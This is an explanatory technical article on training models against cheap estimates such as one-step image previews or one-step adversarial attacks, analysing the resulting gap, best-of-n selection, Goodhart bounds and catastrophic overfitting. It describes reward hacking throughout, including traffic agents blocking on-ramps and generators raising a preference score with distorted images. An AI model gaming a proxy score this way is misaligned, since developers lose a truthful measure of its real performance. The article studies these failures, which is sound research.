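# Training on cheap estimates of an output instead of the output users receive

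## What is scored and what is shipped

Developers often improve a generative AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to raise the scores. Producing a finished output can take a lot of time and memory, so many methods score a stand-in instead, such as a one-step preview of an image, a truncated attempt at a task, a draft answer, or text from a faster engine. The stand-in can differ from what users receive, so its score can rise while the finished output stays the same or gets worse.

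Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) ran it with 50 steps in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, so a user of that set-up receives the picture produced by the fiftieth step. Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), a training method from *ImageReward* (2023), stops sooner. At a random step near the end (one of the last 20, in the version Clark and colleagues describe), the model predicts the finished picture in a single jump, and a scoring program rates that prediction. If the jump comes early, the prediction is blurry. Training changes the model so that these predictions score higher, but users still receive the 50-step picture.

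The practice is still in use. *CRAFT* (2026), which teaches an image generator to depict particular subjects from reference pictures, uses single-step ReFL because it needs little memory and trains stably.

### How models generate, and how training changes them

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. In a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the network takes in a noisy picture and the user's prompt and estimates the noise in the picture. A sampling program removes part of that noise and feeds the result back into the network, repeating until a clean picture remains. A number called the seed determines the random starting noise. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture. Flow-matching models, a related family that includes Flux, also turn noise into a picture in steps, and the network predicts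 the direction of each step.

Language models write one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, then a program picks one, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network. The final answer to a hard question may come only after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

To train by gradient, a program computes how much the score would change if each weight rose slightly, using backpropagation, which works backwards from the score through every operation that led to it. The program then moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. This requires every operation between the weights and the score to be smooth, and neither picking a token nor applying a pass-or-fail test is smooth.

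Reinforcement learning gets around the break. The model produces several outputs, the scoring rule rates them, and training makes the choices that led to the better ones more likely. The model's policy gives the probability of each possible action in the current state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scheme for images, where the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward arrives only at the last step. A rollout is one complete sequence of actions generated for scoring.

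The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict human preference. The ImageReward model learned from 136,892 pairs of images that people had ranked. On new prompts, it chose the same image as a human in 65.14% of comparisons, while guessing would give 50%. *ImageReward* reports that two human annotators also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time.

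### The gap and reward error

Let y be the deployed output: what the user receives, the result of the full generation process with the settings in service. Let ŷ be the estimate, the cheaper stand-in that training scores, and let R be the scoring rule. With θ for the model's weights and E for an average over prompts and seeds, three quantities follow:

- the true objective, J(θ) = E[R(y)]
- the optimized objective, Ĵ(θ) = E[R(ŷ)]
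- the gap, Δ(θ) = Ĵ(θ) − J(θ)

A positive gap means that the estimate scores better than the output users receive. A picture that looks finished counts as deployed only if the service delivers it to users. In *LeapAlign*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated images in 25 steps during training and in 50 steps for evaluation. If users get the 50-step version, the completed 25-step picture is also an estimate.

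J is "true" only relative to R, and R itself may be a poor measure of what people want. This is reward error, the more familiar problem. If U(y) stands for the value that people actually place on the deployed output, on the same scale as R, the total error splits into two parts:

Ĵ − E[U(y)] = (Ĵ − J) + (J − E[U(y)])

The first bracket is the gap and the second is the average reward error. Scoring the deployed output removes the gap and leaves the reward error where it was. The two can occur separately or together:

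| | Right rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output: the deployed one** | A program checks the final answer to a maths problem against the known solution | A reward model rates finished pictures and overlooks malformed limbs |
| **Wrong output: an estimate** | A developer who wants easily compressed pictures measures compression on a blurry preview | A reward model that overlooks malformed limbs rates a blurry preview |

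The compression example shows that a score can mislead even when it is calculated exactly. Clark and colleagues trained a model to make pictures that lose little under JPEG compression. Their score was the negative squared difference between the finished picture and its decompressed copy. If they had scored a blurry preview instead, it would have scored better than the sharp picture the user gets, because JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail and the preview has little to discard.

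Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several scoring rules, including HPS, a reward model for human preference. The HPS score rose, but the pictures came out oversaturated, with distorted rackets and duplicated limbs. The team also collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with such artifacts, and HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 108 pairs, close to the 101 expected by chance. A more accurate estimate of the finished picture would not fix this, because HPS is unreliable even on finished pictures.

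He and colleagues use a formal definition of reward hacking that is relevant to this area. A stand-in reward is hackable if some policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the policy training started from. Both rewards in that definition judge the same final image, so the definition doesn't cover the gap between a cheap estimate and the output users receive.

A reward model trained on clean pictures may score blurry ones inaccurately. If the error disappears when the same model scores the finished picture, it comes from the gap between the estimate being scored and the output users receive, rather than from a flaw in the scoring rule.

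### Why developers score estimates anyway

Memory is one reason for training on estimates. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every operation, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps (*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, 2023). A program can store only some of the results and recompute the rest, but this takes more computing time. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a paper on video generation, peak memory rose from 56 to 75 gigabytes when gradients ran through the last four steps instead of only the last one.

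Scoring a preview also saves time, especially when a program has to compare many candidates. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) describes a method that denoises several pictures side by side and, at checkpoints, scores a quick preview of each to help choose which to continue. But *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews* (2026) reports that pictures from three or four steps of a standard sampler are often blurry and differ substantially in structure from the full version.

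Long computations can also make gradients very large or very small. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace the problem to the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 50 steps, a small change grows about 117-fold if each step multiplies it by 1.1, and shrinks to about 0.005 of its size if each step multiplies it by 0.9. In practice, Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew with the number of steps they passed through, and that training on an aesthetic score gave worse results beyond ten steps.

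That finding does not by itself justify scoring a preview, because a developer can send the gradient back through fewer steps and still score the finished picture. Clark and colleagues did this with their method, DRaFT. They ran all 50 steps, scored the result, and in the most efficient versions sent the gradient back through only the last step. This gradient only approximates the gradient of J, but the score is for the finished picture, so there is no gap as long as the service uses the same sampler. ReFL has a gap because it shortens the generation as well.

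### When a gap matters

Suppose A and B are two settings of the same model, such as two candidate versions or the weights before and after a round of training. A's deployed outputs average 6.0 on a ten-point scale and B's average 5.5, so A is better, but the developer sees only the scores of the estimates.

| Setting | Deployed output | Estimate, if the gap is constant | Estimate, if the gap varies |
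|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.5 (gap 0.5) | 6.5 (gap 0.5) |
| B | 5.5 | 6.0 (gap 0.5) | 7.5 (gap 2.0) |

With a constant gap the developer reads every score half a point too high and still picks A. A constant gap of three points would do no more harm. With the varying gap, B appears to lead by a full point and the developer ships the worse model. In general:

Ĵ(B) − Ĵ(A) = [J(B) − J(A)] + [Δ(B) − Δ(A)]

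Here that is 1.0 = −0.5 + 1.5. The ranking reverses when the difference between the gaps has the opposite sign to the real difference and is larger in size. If it is smaller, the margin is wrong but the order is still right. The same holds for training by gradient, because the gradient of Ĵ is the gradient of J plus the gradient of Δ, and a constant Δ has zero gradient. If A is the model before training and B is the model after it, training raised the estimate's score by 1.0 while the deployed output's score fell by 0.5. This is called exploitation, an increase in the estimate's score that comes from a wider gap and not from a better deployed output.

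A similar reversal happens with real images. *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) reports that standard reward models rank early previews inconsistently with the clean images that follow. These rankings compare individual images rather than versions of a model, but keeping the top-scoring preview is the same kind of mistake as shipping B.

### A bound from distance

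If the estimate closely resembles the deployed output, one would expect the gap to be small. There is a simple inequality behind this. Suppose that R changes by at most L for each unit of change in the output. The smallest L for which this always holds is the Lipschitz constant of R. Pair each estimate with the deployed output for the same prompt and seed, and write ‖ŷ − y‖ for the distance between them. Then:

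|Δ| = |E[R(ŷ) − R(y)]| ≤ E[|R(ŷ) − R(y)|] ≤ L · E[‖ŷ − y‖]

The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, and the second applies L to each pair. So the size of the gap is at most L times the mean distance. If L is 4 points per unit and the mean distance is 0.5, the gap is between −2 and +2. If that holds for both settings in the example, an apparent lead is certain to be real only when it exceeds 4 points, so B's 1-point lead may not be real.

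The distance between the cheap estimate and the full output is easy to measure wherever both exist. Liang and colleagues compute it during training, in the compressed representation that Flux uses, and give less weight to examples where the two differ greatly. For text, distance is a less reliable guide to the score, because a small edit, such as changing one digit, can make a right answer wrong and lose all the credit.

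Nobody has a practical way to compute L exactly when R is a neural network of realistic size. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Even approximating L within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025).

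A cruder method is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds, which is valid but compounds the slack at every layer. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tried this on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, which they took from the steepest slope on sample images. With an L anywhere near that upper bound, the inequality's limit on the gap is far above ten points, the largest gap possible on a ten-point scale.

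The layer-by-layer method can fail outright for reward models that contain transformers, as many do. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention, the core operation of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Finite bounds exist if the inputs stay within a limited range, as pixel values do, but the bounds collected in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) grow with the length of the input sequence and the size of its entries.

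Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to how a network behaves on realistic data, so a developer might use it in the inequality instead. This gives a reasonable guess at the gap for ordinary outputs, but no guarantee, and optimization is not limited to ordinary outputs. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that methods which follow the gradient of a reward while generating an image often raise the score through fine-grained patterns that people cannot see. In such cases, the score changes a lot even though the distance between the images is tiny.

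## When optimization can exploit the gap

The optimized objective Ĵ is the true objective J plus the gap Δ, so their gradients add up in the same way:

∇Ĵ(θ) = ∇J(θ) + ∇Δ(θ)

Here ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight. ∇J points towards better deployed outputs, ∇Δ points towards a wider gap, and training on estimates follows their sum. A small step of size η along that sum has roughly these effects:

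- J changes by η(‖∇J‖² + ∇J·∇Δ)
- Δ changes by η(‖∇Δ‖² + ∇J·∇Δ)

The product ∇J·∇Δ is negative when changes that widen the gap tend to make the deployed output worse. If its magnitude also exceeds ‖∇J‖², the step lowers J.

If a model has two weights, with ∇J = (1, 0), ∇Δ = (−2, 3) and a step size of 0.1, training moves the weights along (−1, 3). The estimate's score rises by 1.0, but the gap widens by 1.1 and the deployed output's score falls by 0.1. If ∇Δ is (0, 3) instead, the estimate's score still rises by 1.0, but the deployed output's score rises by 0.1. A developer who sees only the estimates can't tell these two cases apart.

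### Three conditions

Exploitation needs all of the following:

1. The gap depends on whatever the optimizer changes, such as the weights or the choice of candidate.
2. The optimizer's update responds to that dependence.
3. No score of the deployed output pulls the update back.

If the gap does not depend on the output, it is constant and does not affect the gradient. A constant gap also has no effect when training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. He et al. show that if two images were equally likely before such training, the best policy makes one exp((R₁ − R₂)/β) times as likely as the other, where R₁ and R₂ are their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding three points to both scores therefore leaves the ratio unchanged.

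The gap can also widen without the update reinforcing it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that He and colleagues build on, generates several outputs for each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each output's score. Suppose a change in the weights raises every estimate for a prompt equally but leaves the deployed outputs unchanged. The gap widens, but the subtraction cancels the shared increase, so the update doesn't reinforce it. Backpropagation through the estimate would reinforce it, because the gradient includes every way the weights affect the score.

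Scoring some deployed outputs during training counteracts the incentive to exploit the gap. If a share w of the objective comes from deployed outputs and the rest from estimates, the training gradient is ∇J + (1 − w)∇Δ. In the harmful example above, w = 0.5 leaves the deployed output's score unchanged, and w = 0.75 raises it by 0.05 per step. A penalty on drift is not a substitute, because it limits how far the model moves but contains no information about the deployed output.

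Optimization may not exploit the gap even when all three conditions hold. If the estimates understate real improvements, training can raise J while narrowing the gap.

### Picking the best of many

Selection can exploit the gap without changing the model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates n candidates, scores an estimate of each, and delivers the one with the highest score. Variation in the gap between candidates is enough, because picking the top score favours candidates whose estimates score higher than the actual outputs would.

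This happens even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates should expect to be disappointed. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the others, but less quickly than the original paper reported. For options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

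In a generative model the candidates also differ in true quality. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate's score is their sum, with standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average about 1.77 of that score is true quality and the other 1.77 is error.

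Larger errors raise the winning score and lower the quality that comes with it:

| Standard deviation of error | Winner's score on the estimate | Winner's true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. This corrects the winner's expected value, but it can change which candidate wins only if some estimates are noisier than others. For example, an estimate of 3.0 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 4.0 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.8.

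Selection still helps in every row of the table, and it helps more when there are more candidates. With error of standard deviation 1, the candidate with the highest estimate has an average true quality of 1.09 when chosen from 10 candidates and 2.29 when chosen from 1,000. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that this pattern also holds when quality and error are correlated, provided they are jointly normal and quality varies more than error.

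### When more selection makes things worse

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that 99 estimates in 100 are exact and one in 100, at random, is 10 points too high. The standard deviation of the error is still almost 1. The winner from a group of 10 now has an average true quality of about 1.39, because most groups of 10 contain no faulty estimate. A group of 100 contains at least one faulty estimate 63% of the time, and that candidate wins regardless of its quality. The winner's average true quality drops to 1.09, so choosing from ten times as many candidates gives a worse result.

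With 1,000 candidates, quality recovers to about 1.5, since around ten candidates have the same 10-point bonus and the best of those wins. That recovery depends on the faulty estimates all being wrong by the same amount. If errors have no upper limit, and very large errors are much more common than very high quality, the winner is usually the candidate with the largest error, whatever its quality. Heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve, can cause this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the average quality of outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average returns to that of unselected outputs. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average grows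 without bound.

They also study reinforcement learning with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score a lot while barely moving. Suppose the original policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. A policy that exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand outputs raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats, the unit used here. If the score is instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 requires at least 50 nats. For comparison, the usual formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines, gives about 3.6 nats for the best of 100.

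If the high scores come from error, the policy's outputs have not really improved, and the penalty for the change is small. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also tested two language reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Those tests covered scores for text, so a developer would have to measure separately how the difference between a preview's score and the finished picture's score is distributed. A bounded score rules out infinite tails, but the 10-point example shows that bounded errors can also do harm.

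Light tails are not enough either if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and estimates are exact except for outputs with quality between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with variance 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from those middling outputs, so strict selection delivers a quality of at most about 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it works out at 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need the smallest error to pass.)

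For answers that are simply right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when more candidates start to hurt. They assume normal scores, with a higher mean for right answers (μ_c > μ_w) but a larger spread for wrong ones (σ_w > σ_c). Accuracy first rises with n, then falls towards zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

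n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 260 when they differ by 0.3.

A robotics experiment comes close to directly measuring the gap under selection. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each over five control steps, and a fixed rule scored the prediction for safety and progress. The team deliberately added errors to the simulator, then rescored the winning action with the same rule in an accurate copy. In a task of placing a frying pan, with 10 centimetres of noise in the predicted object positions, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the winner's predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196. Its score in the accurate simulator went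 from 0.004 to −0.001.

That task was one of the worst. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator the rate reached 49.8%, so the errors removed about half of the benefit. Even with a filter that allowed only actions the noisy simulator predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

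Khattar and colleagues also reduced the score's influence by choosing among candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. When the simulated arm reacted too strongly to commands, moderate randomness cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 9.5% to 7.2%. Making the choice nearly random lost most of the benefit of selection, because the score contains real information as well as error.

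### Why correlation before training is not enough

Developers often justify an estimate by showing that its scores correlate with those of finished outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, as in the definition that He and colleagues use for images.

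In a traffic simulator example from Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commuting time. The two correlate under ordinary driving. Reinforcement learning on speed taught autonomous cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the main road fast but left other drivers stuck. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. This is reward error, because speed is a flawed scoring rule. The definition can be extended to the gap by treating the estimate's score as the proxy and the deployed output's score as the true reward.

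A correlation describes the outputs that the model produces now, and optimization changes which outputs matter. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of each output's new probability divided by its old probability, minus 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula for best-of-n, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which gives about 49 for n = 100.

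In the best-of-100 example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 and the proxy gain is 2.51. The bound allows quality to fall by up to 3.5 standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives a tighter bound that still allows a fall of 2.9. Quality rises by 1.77, but only because the errors are normal and independent. With normally distributed scores and no other assumption about the errors, both bounds guarantee an improvement only when the correlation exceeds 0.67 for the best of 10, 0.93 for the best of 100, and 0.99 for the best of 1,000.

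El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach even stricter figures for errors that follow a power law, a type of heavy tail. By their rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select the top 14% of candidates safely, but selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. They also simulated 100,000 settings of a recommendation algorithm, which the developer scored with a test that used the right formula for user satisfaction but underestimated how addictive the content was. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, yet the setting with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best true score among the settings was 56,539.

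The true reward is hidden in the setting Laidlaw and colleagues study, whereas a developer training on estimates can run the full generation and score the deployed output, and so can measure the correlation again during training. A less helpful difference is that their proxy is a fixed function of what the policy does, while a preview comes from the same network that training is changing. After training, a finished picture of the same kind may therefore have a very different preview. The bounds still apply if each outcome is treated as a pair of an estimate and its deployed output. However, they guarantee nothing once training creates pairs that the original model never produced, which selection cannot do because it only makes some existing pairs more common.

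### Noise and bias

Random error that does not depend on the output leaves the average update unchanged. The estimate's score and the deployed output's score then rise together, but more slowly, because training needs more samples to average out the error. The clearest evidence comes from language models trained on finished answers that an unreliable program checks. Those errors are in the reward, but they affect the update in the same way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the outcome depends mainly on the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.5, and training mostly just takes longer. If the difference is zero or negative, training stalls or makes the model worse, and more computing power doesn't help.

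*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker accepted numerical answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Results were worse when it accepted errors on only one side, either too high or too low, than when it accepted both, apparently because the model then had a consistent direction to drift in. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict this difference.

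Some errors persist without becoming more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on program tests that let some faulty code through. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of three model families, although in one run close to half of the reward for these programs went to code with real bugs.

Bias in the update is a separate problem. It makes the average update ∇Ĵ + b, where b comes from how the program computes the update and is not designed to raise either score. The shortened gradient in DRaFT has this kind of bias, although DRaFT has no gap. A mismatch between the sampler that generates the text and the trainer that computes the weight updates also causes bias. Weights can also drift in directions that do not affect the training loss. Unlike exploitation, which raises the estimate's score, bias can lower both scores together, so a developer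 who watches only for a widening gap would miss it.

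## A measured case: training against a one-step attack

Some of the most detailed records of a gap opening during training come from image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make a classifier choose the wrong category by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by making such changes to the training pictures and teaching the classifier to categorise them correctly.

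The usual limit in these experiments lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. Write ε for that limit, x for the picture, δ for the change, and ℓ for the loss, a number that rises as the classifier does worse. Training then looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst small change. Finding that change exactly is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so programs approximate it with the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values:

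- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small step, δ ← δ + α·sign(∇ₓℓ(x + δ)), and trims any entry of δ that exceeds ε. PGD-10 takes ten steps.
- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step, δ = ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(x)).

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate in *Fast is better than free* that N-step PGD training takes about N times as much computation as ordinary training. An epoch (one pass through the training data) with FGSM takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs.

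The estimate here is of an attack's result, since a classifier doesn't generate pictures or text. The definitions carry over if the score is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly. J is that share under the worst allowed change, and Ĵ is the share under the FGSM change. The gap, Ĵ − J, can't be negative, because the FGSM change is one of the allowed changes. In practice, J is also an approximation, though a much better one, because it uses a long PGD search to look for the worst change. Plain FGSM training meets the three conditions for exploitation: the gap depends on the weights, each update lowers the loss at the point FGSM reached, and the objective includes no stronger attack.

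*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced PGD training, justifies it with Danskin's theorem. For smooth losses, the gradient computed at the true worst change to the input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a change that only looks worst based on a single gradient.

FGSM finds the worst change if the loss is linear across the allowed range. But suppose that, along the FGSM direction, the loss is 0.3 at the original picture, climbs to 5 halfway, and falls to 0.2 at full distance. FGSM takes the full step and reaches a loss of only 0.2, while PGD's smaller steps can stop near the peak. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a network trained at 8/255 that had lost its robustness. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they shortened the FGSM step to 2/255 but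 stayed high at 6/255.

### The collapse, batch by batch

For much of a training run, the one-step estimate is accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Until about epoch 23, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. Wong and colleagues had already named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

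Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training with the same kind of network and data. Each epoch was about 380 batches, and Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, or every 25 in a further run. Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights.

Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% between two consecutive once-per-epoch checks, while the network continued to resist FGSM. In more frequent measurements, the fall happened within about 75 batches. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%, so a developer who watched only the latter would have seen an improvement.

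Over the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD changes fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Pan measured every 50 batches and found that the decline started earlier, with the similarity falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Teymourian and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less compute, by comparing two gradients that FGSM training already calculates. In their run, this measure began to drop about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly separated.

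The pictures fail at different times. In Pan's record, 16% of the initially robust pictures failed at least 100 batches before the median one. Most of the early failures were pictures that the healthy network had classified correctly by a small margin.

A check with a stronger attack than the one used in training can still miss the collapse. Pan also tested the network with PGD-3, which takes three steps of 2/255. Accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Pan attributes this to gradient masking, in which the loss around a picture becomes so flat that a short search stalls but a longer one finds the errors. A developer who used PGD-3 as the higher-compute half of a paired check would have concluded that the network had become more robust.

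### A direction the training loss barely registers

Training normally reverses a change in the weights that raises its loss. To find out whether the collapse raises it, Pan evaluated networks on a straight line between the averaged weights w̄, which were still robust, and the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α running from 0 to 1

Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints from before and after the collapse, recomputing the attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness to PGD-10, and the sharpest drop started at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8.

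Along these paths Ĵ, measured by the training loss, is almost flat, so nearly all of the fall in J comes from a wider gap. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapse under the random noise of individual batches, rather than being pushed there by training, and that the loss does almost nothing to bring them back. Averaging cancels much of this drift, which would explain why the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the event. If Pan is right, the collapse is drift rather than exploitation, because it does not require the estimate's score to improve.

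The measurement doesn't settle that, because each path starts from the averaged weights and so can't show whether the loss fell from the training weights just before the collapse to those just after it. The protocol Pan followed also uses heavy label smoothing, which trains the network to give less certain answers. With ten categories and the usual formula, the loss is about 1.44 at best and 2.30 for guessing, so 7.5% of a loss of 2.0 is more than a sixth of the range between them.

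Accuracy leads to a different conclusion from the loss. Accuracy under FGSM rose during the collapse in Pan's runs and roughly doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's. By that measure, the estimate's score rose because the gap widened, which is exploitation. Pan also acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. Random noise alone would not produce such a bias.

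### Rival explanations

The oldest explanation is that training weakens the attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a flexible network can reach a very low FGSM loss in two ways. It can resist every allowed change, or its loss can curve so sharply near each picture that FGSM produces only weak changes. They compared the second outcome to reward hacking.

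The evidence comes from testing a network on attacks computed from a different network. An attack usually works best on the network it was designed for. An undefended Inception v3 classifier had an error rate of 69.6% on one-step attacks computed from its own gradients and 43.8% on attacks from another network. After one-step adversarial training, its own attacks became the weaker ones, with an error rate of 26.6% compared with 36.3% for the other network's attacks. The remedy was to include attacks computed from other, fixed networks in training, because the trained network cannot influence the strength of those attacks.

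He, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the network learns to infer the correct label from the attack. FGSM uses that label to compute the change to the picture, so the change can carry information about it. They gave each picture a random label, computed the FGSM change from it, and checked whether the collapsed network predicted the random label. Guessing would match 10% of the time. The collapsed network matched up to about 40% of the time when the change was limited to 8/255, and over 90% at 16/255.

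They also found that much of this ability depends on a single channel, one of 64 feature detectors in the first layer. With that channel in place, the collapsed network classified 99.3% of FGSM pictures correctly but only 75.9% of unaltered ones, so the attack made pictures easier for it to classify. Removing the channel cut accuracy on FGSM pictures to 13.0% and changed accuracy on unaltered ones by only 0.4 points.

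In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this by comparing the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. If FGSM changes contain a shared pattern for each category, suppressing that pattern should prevent the collapse. When they added a penalty on the pattern at a limit of 16/255, final accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 21% instead of zero. They also found that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights, and penalizing those worked about as well.

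Pan found the damage harder to localize. Restoring the parts of the network that had changed most, which accounted for 20% of the total change, raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. This is compatible with the channel experiment, where removing the channel disabled the shortcut but didn't restore resistance to PGD. The shortcut may depend on a few channels while the lost robustness was spread across many.

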